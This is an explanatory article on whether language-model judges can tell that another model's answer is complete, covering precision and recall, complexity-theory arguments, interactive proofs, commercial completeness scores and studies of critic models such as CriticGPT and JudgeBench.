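# Can a language-model judge tell whether another model's answer is complete?

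## What it means for an answer to be complete, and what a judge is asked

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades, compares or criticises text, usually another language model's answer. Developers adopted such judges because older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly for questions that have many good answers. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the practice and finds that developers use judges to score finished systems, to provide feedback for training new models, and to pick out relevant documents in a search.

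Many of these judges have to say whether an answer is complete, meaning that it contains every item it should, whatever else it contains. If a model tells a patient the wrong dose, a judge can examine the dose in the text, but if the model leaves the dose out, there is nothing to examine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes and suspect that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

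### One answer or two, a verdict or a score

Li and colleagues write a judgement as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the answers being judged and $R$ is the result. The judge grades a single answer when $n = 1$, compares a pair when $n = 2$, and works on a list when $n$ is larger. The result can be a score for each answer, a ranking, or a choice of the best; a yes/no verdict is in effect a score with two values. Developers can also add help to the prompt, usually a reference answer, which someone has already accepted as good, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, typically for one question.

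When a judge compares two answers, it can notice that one lacks a point because the other includes it, without having to think of the point on its own. A reference answer helps in the same way. But comparing two answers doesn't reveal a point that both lack, so the answer the judge prefers may still be badly incomplete. A whole-answer judge, which reads one answer once and returns one overall verdict or score, has no second answer to compare it with, and often no reference either.

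### Twelve problems in a contract

Suppose a client asks a model to list every problem in a contract that has 12. The model lists 9 items. Eight are real problems, and the ninth is a harmless clause that the model misread. The misread clause is a *commission*, a wrong or unsupported item in the answer. The four problems the model missed are *omissions*, items missing from the answer that belong in it.

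Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a study of how well models write answer keys, define the two standard measures with sets. Let $S^*$ be the set of items that belong in the answer and $\hat S$ the set that the answer gives. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S|} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|S^*|} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67.$$

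Precision is the share of the answer's items that are true, and recall is the share of the true items that the answer contains. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.76 here. An answer is complete when its recall is 1, whatever its precision. A review that listed the 12 problems and 50 imaginary ones would be complete even though most of its items were false, so a completeness figure needs a precision figure beside it.

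A judge that knows enough law can check the nine listed items and find that eight are real problems and one is not. That gives it the exact precision and the numerator of recall. It still lacks the denominator, 12, because the list doesn't show how many problems the contract contains. If the contract had contained only those 8 problems, recall would have been 1, and if it had contained 40, recall would have been 0.2. The nine checks would have given the same results in each case, so the judge cannot tell these contracts apart however carefully it examines the list. Chen and colleagues make the same point about people who review answer keys: a reviewer can see and challenge a superfluous item, but has to redo the key-writer's work to find a missing one.

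The judge can still prove the review incomplete without knowing that the true number is 12. It only has to think of one more problem, say that the client's liability has no upper limit. This problem is a *candidate*, an item that may or may not belong in the correct answer. If it does belong and the review doesn't mention it, it becomes a *witness*, a single item that proves the review incomplete. The verdict "complete" has no witness, because no single item can show that nothing is missing.

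### Grading the judge

Precision and recall measure the quality of a review. To test the judge, a researcher gives it reviews that she knows to be complete or incomplete and records which ones it flags as incomplete. The *detection rate* is the share of incomplete reviews that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete reviews that it flags. Both rates are needed because a judge that flags every review has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if the judge's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and its false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

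When the judge returns a score, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. Suppose the judge gives two complete reviews 8 and 6 out of 10, and two incomplete ones 7 and 5. If the researcher flags every score of 7 or below, the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 50%. If she flags only scores of 5 or below, the detection rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 0%. The *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots detection against false alarms for every possible cutoff, does not depend on this choice. It equals the probability that the judge scores a random complete review above a random incomplete one, with 0.5 as chance. In the example, the complete review scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (8 over 7, 8 over 5, 6 over 5), so the AUC is 0.75. A prompt that makes the judge uniformly stricter will raise the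 detection rate without changing the AUC, so a higher detection rate alone is not evidence that the judge separates complete from incomplete reviews any better.

*Paired discrimination* is a less demanding test. The researcher takes a contract review that lists all 12 problems, deletes one, and has the judge score both versions. She repeats this over many reviews. The result is the share of pairs in which the flawed version scores lower, with ties counting half. If the flawed version scores lower in 40 pairs out of 100, the same in 40 and higher in 20, the result is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a judge that passes both versions every time gets exactly 0.5. Because both versions concern the same contract, differences between contracts cannot affect the comparison. Fox and colleagues also test errors of commission, by adding or altering a fact instead of removing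 one, so that they can compare the two kinds of error. They treat the result as an upper limit on how well the judge could do in real use, because nobody would have the corrected version available then.

### Where the missing items could be found

How hard the judge's job is depends on where it could look for what is missing.

Sometimes the question itself lists what a complete answer must cover. If a client asks what a contract provides on termination, liability and late payment, and the review covers only two of these, the judge can find the omission by checking the review against the question. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, tested its completeness judge on 45 invented examples built around users' requests. GPT-5.6, used as the judge, matched the correct label on all 45. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, passed several answers that addressed only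 part of the request. The test was small and run by the product's maker, but it suggests that a strong model can keep track of a handful of explicit requests.

A source document can instead supply the requirements for a complete answer. For example, a client may want every payment date in a contract, or a doctor may want a note of everything established in a consultation. The judge has all the material, though it may run to many pages, and must still decide which parts belong in the answer, since a good note leaves things out. Fox and colleagues check whether the facts in the transcript appear in the note, which is a stricter and more measurable standard than good clinical writing. Importance was harder to grade consistently. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect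 agreement). A different pair of models, using a written grading scale on a larger set of details, reached 0.66.

A stated rule may determine what a complete answer must include. "List every capitalised term that the contract uses but never defines" has one right answer, which a short program could compute. Chen and colleagues apply rules of this type, such as "contains a double letter", to a short printed list of words. Nobody can dispute what the full set is, and because every candidate is on the page, a judge can test each word in turn.

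The twelve problems are different because the prompt doesn't list them in any form. The judge can read the contract, but the defects aren't marked, and a missing cap on liability isn't in the text at all. The same holds for all the bugs in a program, all the risks of a plan, or everything a worried patient ought to hear. The judge has to supply the list itself. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge chatbots' answers to medical questions without such a list and found AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

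In principle, a judge can check whether an answer is complete by working carefully through the prompt, provided that the question, a source or a rule supplies the required items. Otherwise, the judge must already know what the answer should include. In practice, a judge may not look for the items even when the prompt contains them. Fox and colleagues built eight simple whole-answer judges with no reasoning budget, so the judges could not write text for themselves before answering. Their AUCs on omissions ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, even though the transcript in the prompt contained every missing fact.

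### What evaluation products call completeness

Several companies sell ready-made completeness scores, but they define completeness differently. Arize's score measures whether the assistant finished every active request in the conversation. If a user wants a password reset and a billing address updated, and the assistant only resets the password, the conversation is incomplete. The score ignores correctness, so an answer that the assistant has delivered can count as complete even if it is factually wrong. Other scores exist for accuracy. In Arize's own test, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disagreed with the labels on the cases where a wrong answer was supposed to pass.

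Splunk sells a competing product, Agent Observability, which was called Galileo before its acquisition. In a guide to the product, Splunk explains that the judge compares the response with its own knowledge of the topic, and so cannot find a gap in information outside common knowledge. The guide's example, the discovery of penicillin, is within any large model's knowledge. On the product's reference page, *Completeness*, Splunk instead defines the score as a measure of how fully the response covers the relevant information in the documents supplied with the question. A response that covers those documents perfectly but omits a well-known fact missing from them would pass under the reference page's definition and lose marks under the guide's.

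Suppose the client in the contract example asked for a list of problems and a summary of the termination terms, and the model delivered the list of nine problems and the summary. On Arize's definition, the review could well pass despite the misread clause, because the model answered both requests. A judge of the kind in Splunk's guide might detect that the review overlooks the unlimited liability, which is a familiar trap, but it could not detect a clause that contradicts the client's unpublished price list.

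Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, which covers systems that search a store of documents before they answer, defines response completeness as recall against an expected answer that the developer supplies. If that expected answer were a lawyer's list of all 12 problems, the four omissions would count against the review. The review might still pass, because the judge gives a score from 1 to 5 and by default a 3 is enough.

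Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a different standard depending on whether there is a reference. The judge prompts in AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro* reserve the top grade for answers with all the necessary information when the developer has supplied a reference, and tell the judge to disregard accuracy. Without a reference, an answer may omit minor details. Even with a reference, the judge has to decide what was "required" or "important". AWS and Arize also disagree about an assistant that cannot answer. If the context lacks the information and the answer says so, the AWS prompt with a reference counts the answer as complete, while Arize never counts reporting a blocker as completion. Academic usage is no more settled. DeLucia and colleagues list eight definitions from the literature on medical chatbots alone, some of which depend on whether an omission could harm the patient.

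A completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge compared the answer with. The main views of such judges differ on where the judge gets the items that the answer lacks. One view holds that the judge can get them only by doing the task itself, so it must be able to solve it. Another holds that judging is easier than solving, because a model shown a finished answer may notice a gap that it would have left in its own. A third holds that the items must come from a list that exists separately from the answer, and that a judge without such a list cannot check completeness at all.

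## The case that checking completeness requires solving the task

A judge can prove an answer incomplete by pointing to one missing item, but to prove it complete, the judge has to rule out every item the answer doesn't mention. The view that a judge must solve the task to check completeness starts from this difference.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a proposal for classifying methods of checking model output, writes the two claims as formulas. If $P(x)$ means that $x$ belongs in the correct answer and $A$ is the answer given, then

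$$\forall x \in A : P(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x : P(x) \Rightarrow x \in A.$$

Everything in an answer can be right without the answer being complete, and a complete answer can still contain errors. In one of Yin's tests, a system answered "2" to a maths problem whose solutions are 0 and 2. The checking program substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It never tried 0, because the system had not proposed it.

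### Short proofs of "incomplete"

Complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems take, has names for this difference. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. ("Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

Suppose the task is to list every way of seating 20 guests in a row that keeps certain people apart. A single seating plan is easy to check, so one valid plan missing from the list proves that the list is incomplete. Deciding whether a list is incomplete is therefore an NP problem, and deciding whether it is complete is a coNP problem. There may be no short proof that a list is complete, and checking every possible order would mean checking about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them. Most researchers believe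 that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are right, then for some tasks there are complete lists that have no short proof of completeness.

A coNP question can still be easy if the judge can check every candidate, as with a short printed list of words. Difficulty arises when there are too many candidates to check.

The simplest hard case is an answer that reports finding nothing. A judge should pass "there are no valid seating plans" only if none exist, so a judge that always grades such answers correctly can determine whether the task has a solution. Likewise, to grade the report "I found no bugs" correctly, a judge has to determine whether the program contains a bug.

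In the worst case, a longer answer doesn't make it easier for the judge to tell whether anything is missing. *The Three-Color and Two-Color Tantrix(TM) Rotation Puzzle Problems are NP-Complete* (2007) describes the "another-solution problem", which asks whether a puzzle has any solution besides those already given. For satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true by choosing which of its variables are true, this question is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest questions in NP. *Mixed Cycle Cover Problem with Required-Edge Constraints* (2026) adds that for satisfiability and a family of related puzzles, the question stays NP-complete when any fixed number of solutions is given.

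### Turning a judge into a solver

A more direct argument uses the judge to do the task. Let $V$ be the set of all candidates and $S^*$, as before, the true items, so that an answer $A$ is complete when $S^* \subseteq A$. Now imagine a judge that returns the right verdict on every possible $A$. To find out whether a candidate $x$ is a true item, show the judge an answer containing every candidate except $x$. If $x$ is a true item, this answer lacks it and the judge returns "incomplete". If $x$ is not, the answer lacks nothing that matters and the judge returns "complete". So

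$$x \in S^* \iff \text{the judge calls } V \setminus \{x\} \text{ incomplete},$$

and $|V|$ calls, one for each candidate, reveal the whole of $S^*$.

Suppose a contract has five suspicious features: (a) unlimited liability, (b) no right to terminate, (c) two conflicting payment dates, (d) foreign governing law and (e) automatic renewal. In this example, only (a) and (c) are problems for the client.

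| Answer shown to the judge | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, e | incomplete | a is a problem |
| a, c, d, e | complete | b is not |
| a, b, d, e | incomplete | c is a problem |
| a, b, c, e | complete | d is not |
| a, b, c, d | complete | e is not |

The person making the calls needs no legal knowledge, and after five verdicts she has the correct review.

If the judge also names a missing item whenever it returns "incomplete", she needs fewer calls. She starts with an empty answer and adds a, then c, as the judge names them, and the third call returns "complete". In general, this takes $|S^*| + 1$ calls. *Enumeration Complexity* (2023) formally defines the same task as taking a set of solutions and either finding one that is not in the set or reporting that none is missing. *Enumeration of the Monomials of a Polynomial and Related Complexity Classes* (2010) proves that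 repeated calls, starting from the empty set, list every solution. Conversely, a program that lists solutions can test whether a list of 8 items is complete by running until it has produced 9 solutions or stopped. If it produces 9, at least one of them is missing from the list, and if it stops earlier, comparing its output with the list gives the verdict.

The argument is more convincing when the judge names a missing item than when it only gives verdicts. The verdict-only version relies on reviews that include every suspicious feature but one, which nobody would submit. And if each candidate is easy to check, a reviewer could check all $|V|$ of them without a judge. The naming judge receives only sensible partial reviews and supplies items that nobody suggested to it. A verdict-only judge can do nearly as well if it can handle very long answers. If an answer leaves out half the candidates,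 a verdict of "incomplete" means that the missing half contains a true item. Repeatedly halving the set known to contain a true item finds one among a million candidates in about 20 further calls.

The reduction shows that a perfect judge can solve the task over several calls, but a single judgement may still take less effort than a solution. If listing 12 problems takes 13 calls, each call could take as little as a thirteenth of the effort of a full review.

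The judge's ability to find items also has to cover the whole list, which can be much harder than finding some of it. *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions* (2026) constructs a problem in which a computer can quickly find any fixed number of solutions, but finding one more solution, given a list of any length, is as hard as any search problem whose solutions are quick to check. The problem is artificial, so it isn't evidence about contracts or medical notes, but it rules out the general argument that anyone who can produce good items can also tell when the list is finished.

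### What a reviewer can certify by asking questions

The difficulty so far has been one of computation, since a judge with unlimited time could try every candidate. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a reviewer who never misjudges a candidate but can ask only a limited number of questions. Their Observation 2 gives her a perfect oracle, which correctly classifies any candidate she puts to it, and then makes three assumptions:

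- She can ask only about candidates that she can name.
- She has fewer questions than there are candidates outside the answer.
- She has no certificate of size or coverage, such as the number of true items or a list of the areas they must span.

Suppose a judge can ask an oracle whether a given item belongs in the answer, but doesn't have enough questions to cover every candidate the answer leaves out. She can find every wrong item by asking about each entry, but she can't certify that nothing is missing, because she never asks about at least one omitted candidate, $y$. All else being equal, the oracle's replies are the same whether or not $y$ belongs in the answer, so no method of turning those replies into a verdict can be right in both cases.

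An example from Chen and colleagues shows the difference between the two kinds of error. They asked Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, for every word meaning a thing from which people make copies. WordNet, the dictionary database used as the reference, lists "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The model found the first two, omitted "pilot", and added words that WordNet doesn't list for this sense, such as "copy" and "specimen". A reviewer with the oracle can rule out "copy" by asking about it, but she has to think of "pilot" herself before she can ask about it.

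A review process that only deletes bad items therefore can't improve recall. In the earlier example of a contract with 12 problems, deleting the misread clause from the answer raises precision from 8/9 to 1, but recall stays at 8/12 however many rounds follow.

Observation 2 applies to human reviewers as much as to models, but it has limits. A reviewer can still think of "pilot" by luck or experience, and the reviewers in Chen and colleagues' experiments did volunteer outside items, though often wrong ones. The observation doesn't apply to a short printed list, where the reviewer can ask about every candidate. It also doesn't account for background knowledge. A lawyer who has read hundreds of similar contracts knows where problems usually occur. If she has checked those places, she can reasonably think a further problem unlikely, which is useful to a client even though it doesn't guarantee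 that she has found every problem.

### Judges that are right about most answers

Both arguments concern a judge that is right about every possible answer, but developers often need only a judge that does well on the answers their models actually write. Such a judge can use cues that have little to do with the missing items. For example, a contract review that stops at page 10 of 40 or misspells the client's name was probably done carelessly, and careless reviews tend to leave things out.

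Suppose 50 of 100 reviews are visibly careless, and 10 of those are complete, compared with 40 of the 50 careful ones. A judge that knows no law and flags every careless review will catch 40 of the 50 incomplete reviews and wrongly flag 10 of the 50 complete ones. Its detection rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 20% and its AUC is 0.80.

This judge couldn't name any missing problem, and its paired discrimination would be 0.5, because deleting a problem from a review leaves the style unchanged. Its AUC would also fall to 0.5 if every review were equally polished. A language model may write just as fluently when it has missed four problems as when it has missed none, so a good AUC on one set of answers may not carry over to another.

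The reduction also requires much higher accuracy than ordinary judging. Suppose a naming judge is right on 95% of calls, with independent errors. Listing 12 problems takes 13 correct calls in a row, which has probability $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$. The judge would score about 95% in a test of single answers, but the solver built from it would fail about half the time. *Enumeration of the Monomials of a Polynomial and Related Complexity Classes* handles random errors by repeating each call until the chance of a wrong result is small enough. Repetition won't help if the judge doesn't recognise a certain type of clause as a problem, because it will miss that clause on every call.

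### Answers that carry a certificate

For some tasks, even a perfect verdict takes little computation, because a certificate shows that nothing is missing. A polynomial of degree $n$ has exactly $n$ complex roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. Suppose an answer gives the roots of $x^3 - 3x + 2$ as 1 (twice) and −2. The judge can confirm that no root is missing without solving the cubic, by multiplying out $(x-1)^2(x+2)$ and getting the original polynomial back. The reduction doesn't turn this judge into a useful solver, because it would have to call the judge separately for every complex number.

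A judge given the total number of items can detect that an answer is missing some without being able to supply them. For example, a reviewer who learns that a contract has 12 problems and confirms eight of them in the answer knows that four are missing, but she may not know what they are.

An argument by cases can serve as a certificate even when there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose the task is to find every prime $p$ for which $p+2$ and $p+4$ are also prime. The only answer is 3, which gives 3, 5 and 7. Dividing $p$ by 3 must leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2. If the remainder is 0, $p$ is 3 itself, since no other multiple of 3 is prime. If it is 1, $p+2$ is a multiple of 3 greater than 3, so it is not prime. If it is 2, the same is true of $p+4$. The judge can check these three cases without searching the primes.

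*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a grading prompt that requires this kind of argument. If a question asks for all solutions, the judge must mark an answer incomplete when it proves only examples or a subset that may not be exhaustive. The judge then looks for a missing step in the reasoning, which is easier to notice than a missing solution that could be anything. Under this standard, an answer of "3" with no argument fails, even though 3 is the only solution. The judge grades whether the answer proves that it is complete, but many users would only want to know whether it is complete.

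Proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check proofs written in a formal language, can do this checking mechanically. But a successful check establishes completeness only if the theorem includes the claim that there are no other solutions. Yin gives the example of Safe, a system that uses Lean to verify each step of a model's reasoning. A language model writes the formal statements that Lean checks, including the division into cases, so every step could pass even if the model forgot a case.

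Some checks that look like certificates work only by solving the problem again. For the answer "2", Yin proposes having algebra software compute the full solution set and compare it with the answer, which reveals the missing 0.

### Questioning a stronger model

A judge without a written certificate may still be able to question the system that produced the answer. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Around 1990, computer scientists found a way to use such questions to check how many solutions a logical formula has, even when there are far too many combinations to try. The verifier can then compare the confirmed total with the number of correct items in the answer.

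The small formula "x or y" illustrates the method. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its solutions are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Suppose the answer omits (1,1) and the prover claims there are only two solutions.

1. The verifier replaces the formula with the polynomial $f(x,y) = x + y - xy$, which equals 1 for every solution and 0 otherwise. The number of solutions is the sum of $f$ over the four combinations. Both parties do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, say 101.
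2. The verifier asks for the polynomial $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1)$. The honest reply is $x + 1$, but then $g(0) + g(1) = 3$, which would expose the lie. The prover has to send a different straight line whose two values add up to 2, for example $g(x) = 1$.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. The true value of $g(5)$ is 6, and the prover has committed itself to 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false line agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 possible picks.
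4. The verifier asks for $h(y) = f(5,y)$. The honest reply is $5 - 4y$, with $h(0) + h(1) = 6$. The prover needs a sum of 1, so it has to send a false line again. The verifier picks a random $y$, calculates $f(5,y)$ itself and compares the result with $h(y)$. The two agree for at most one pick.

The lie goes undetected with a probability of at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime can make this probability as small as needed. For a formula with 100 variables, the same procedure takes 100 rounds, while trying every combination would take about $10^{30}$ checks. The prover has to do the full count, while the verifier only has to evaluate short polynomials. So a judge can confirm that an answer is complete even if it couldn't have produced the answer itself, provided that it can question a system that has solved the task.

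*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a person who questions a language model. In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. For each check, the organiser picks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, each check has at least a $1/J$ chance of finding it, whatever the model tells her. She rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to keep the probability of accepting a false claim below a limit chosen in advance.

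Simple random checks save little work when only one thing is wrong. If one of 20 requirements has a conflict, the organiser has to check 19 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. The counting method is much more efficient because a single missing solution changes the polynomials at almost every point the verifier might pick.

The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues also has two conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false, and whoever applies the method must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. The organiser can meet these conditions because the requirements are on record and easy to look up. The claim "This review lists every problem in the contract" is different because there is no formula to turn into a polynomial and no register of problems to sample from, and two good lawyers may disagree about whether a clause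 is a problem.

Yin argues that fact-checking, diagnosis and legal analysis can be complete only relative to a rule that someone has written down. The Alvarado score, which doctors use when they suspect appendicitis, has eight inputs. A program can confirm that a patient's record contains all eight, but not that the doctor has considered every other cause of the pain. Yin argues from the nature of such tasks and offers no theorem, but reviewing the contract is a task of this kind. A judge can still question the model that wrote the review, or hear a second model argue against it in a debate. But without a formal claim to test, no number of satisfactory replies puts a known limit on the chance that the review missed a problem.

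## The case that judging an answer is easier than producing it

A judge can be useful even if its grades aren't guaranteed to be correct. If judging is easier than solving, a model will grade a finished answer correctly more often, or with less effort, than it would write a correct one. It could then find gaps in the work of an equally capable model.

One argument for this view is that recognising a problem is easier than recalling it. A lawyer who forgets automatic renewal in her own review will often agree that it is a problem when a colleague mentions it. The judge can also build on the writer's work. Given the review with eight real problems, it can look for others, and if the review has sections on liability and payment but none on termination, it can guess that the writer didn't check the termination terms. Developers can also give the judge help that the writer lacked, such as more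 computation, a program that runs the code under review, or a rival model's criticism.

A judge can check a wrong item directly because it is in the answer, but it can check for a missing item only after someone has named it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the assumption behind this kind of oversight by noting that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". Verifying starts from a bug that someone has already found. A completeness judge therefore needs a source of candidates, which could be its own second reading, a model trained to criticise answers, or an opponent arguing against the answer.

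### A second reading

A model can be much better at detecting an incomplete review than at writing a complete one. Suppose it notices each of the contract's 12 problems with probability 2/3, independently. On average its review will contain 8 of them, and the chance that it contains all 12 is $(2/3)^{12}$, which is less than 1%. If the same model judges a review that omits four of the problems, by rereading the contract and looking for anything missing, it only has to notice one of the four to show that the review is incomplete. The chance of that is $1 - (1/3)^4 = 80/81$, or about 99%. This is compatible with the reduction from judging to solving, since combining the problems found in enough such readings would produce a full review.

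The advantage shrinks as the review improves. If only one problem is missing, a second reading finds it with probability 2/3, so the judge passes a third of such reviews. Three independent readings would raise the detection rate to 26/27, or about 96%, but take three times as much work.

But extra readings help only with problems that the model misses by chance. A judge built on the same model will also miss whatever the writer missed for lack of knowledge, however often it rereads the contract. Each extra reading may also lead the judge to report harmless clauses as omissions, which raises the false-alarm rate. How much easier judging is in practice depends on how often models miss things by chance rather than for lack of knowledge, which only experiments can show.

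### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared three abilities within one model. The main task was to summarise a single aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained the model to write these summaries, to judge whether a summary was flawed, and to describe a flaw. In their example, the flaw is an omission. The summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

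To put the abilities on one scale, they measured how much each helped in choosing between two summaries by the same model.

| Ability | What the model does | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Writes a summary | The average quality of one summary |
| Discriminating | Estimates the probability that a summary is flawed | The quality of whichever of two summaries the model rates as less likely to be flawed |
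| Critiquing | Names a flaw in each summary | The quality of whichever of two summaries has the less serious flaw, according to people who read the critiques |

On this scale, a chosen summary that wins 50% of comparisons with an ordinary one is no improvement, and the highest possible win rate is 75%. Both discriminating and critiquing improved on generating, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. This is weaker support for the view than it may seem, because any ranking better than chance produces some improvement. The improvement shows that the model's judgements contained information about quality, but not that the model could reliably tell good summaries from bad ones.

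For summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing, and the gap didn't close as the models grew. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express. They also suggest that the model may instead recognise the style of a particular human writer whose summaries tend to be flawed. A judge that relies on style can flag a summary without detecting what it lacks, like the judge in the previous section that flagged careless contract reviews. But critiquing worked better than discriminating on two artificial tasks, adding large numbers and answering sets of reading-comprehension questions.

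Critiquing also had an advantage in this comparison. People (or, for the artificial tasks, a program) checked whether each critique was valid, so the model could suggest flaws it had little confidence in. The researchers deliberately chose artificial tasks in which a critique is easier to check than the answer, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of every task. A critique of a plan to solve climate change, for instance, may raise an economic question that is as hard to settle as the original question.

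Another experiment was more relevant to omissions. Paid labellers wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. For summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise in 54% of cases on their own and 78% with the critiques. Most of the model's critiques were about missing coverage, and the labellers' criticisms also increased most in that category. So even in 2022, a model could suggest missing points that people then accepted as real, at least when both had the source text.

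But these counts include only the flaws that somebody noticed. To find out how many the labellers missed, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of some summaries to plant a flaw that would be hard to detect and record it. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when shown eight critiques written by a model. The writers judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms to be valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the labellers weren't just accepting more bad suggestions. The 45% is for misleading summaries in general, not for omissions specifically. The model also couldn't have certified a summary as complete by finding nothing to criticise, because the setup forced it to write a critique even of a perfect one.

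Saunders and colleagues also tested whether criticism was a good use of computation, and found no clear advantage over redoing the work when the task was summarization. Using the model's best critiques to rewrite a summary gave results similar to writing several new summaries and keeping the best, for roughly the same amount of computation. Rewriting a summary several times without any critique and keeping the best version seemed to work better than either.

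### Critics trained to find bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of critiques that human raters preferred.

To count missed bugs, McAleese and colleagues needed to know which bugs were there, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one. Raters who had these descriptions could check whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug. The raters also scored each critique's comprehensiveness from 1 to 7, according to whether it left out any clear and severe problem. This measure is less reliable, because a rater who doesn't notice a problem can't mark the critique down for omitting it.

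CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reviewers' shorter critiques, gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order of importance. They estimate that a model not trained to write critiques would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT on these bugs.

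A critic can also catch more bugs by making more claims. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the inserted bug, but also to report bugs that didn't exist. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking one by a quality score plus a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produced more comprehensive critiques with more false reports. The researchers don't know which balance is best for training.

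When contractors worked from CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's but were no more comprehensive. The contractors could recognise many of the false reports but rarely supplied what CriticGPT had missed, which fits the earlier argument that deleting bad items can raise precision but not recall. Their reviews were still much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, because CriticGPT had given them more possible bugs to consider.

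The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated answers rated flawless, without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The results show that a critic can direct people to serious faults that an earlier rater missed, but they don't measure how many faults the critic also missed.

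Most of this evidence concerns errors in what an answer contains, not omissions. CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quoted piece of the answer, which works well when a line of code does the wrong thing. A comment about a missing security check can be attached to the line where the check should have been, but a feature that the programmer forgot entirely may have no obvious line to quote. The inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own, and the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues name both as limitations.

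### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

If judging is easier than solving, a judge should be able to grade answers to some questions that it can't answer itself. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) expected instead that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and they used this idea to build *JudgeBench*, a difficult test for judges.

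*JudgeBench* takes its answer pairs from hard questions that GPT-4o answered several times, with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This produced 350 pairs, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got no credit if its preference changed. Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. *JudgeBench* also covers reward models, which are trained to score answers numerically, and the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts their accuracy at 59% to 64%.

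The selection of questions partly explains this result. Tan and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o always answered correctly, and those are the questions on which it would probably judge best. The judges also couldn't rely on differences in style, because one model wrote both answers in each pair. The test therefore shows that judging can be unreliable where solving is unreliable and superficial cues are gone, but not that the two are equally hard across all questions. Tan and colleagues also warn that the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o. The judges date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

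One prompt in the test required the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. A judge that follows this prompt has to solve the task first, so even a good score would not be evidence that judging is easier than answering. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so the test also didn't measure how well a judge detects an answer that is correct but incomplete.

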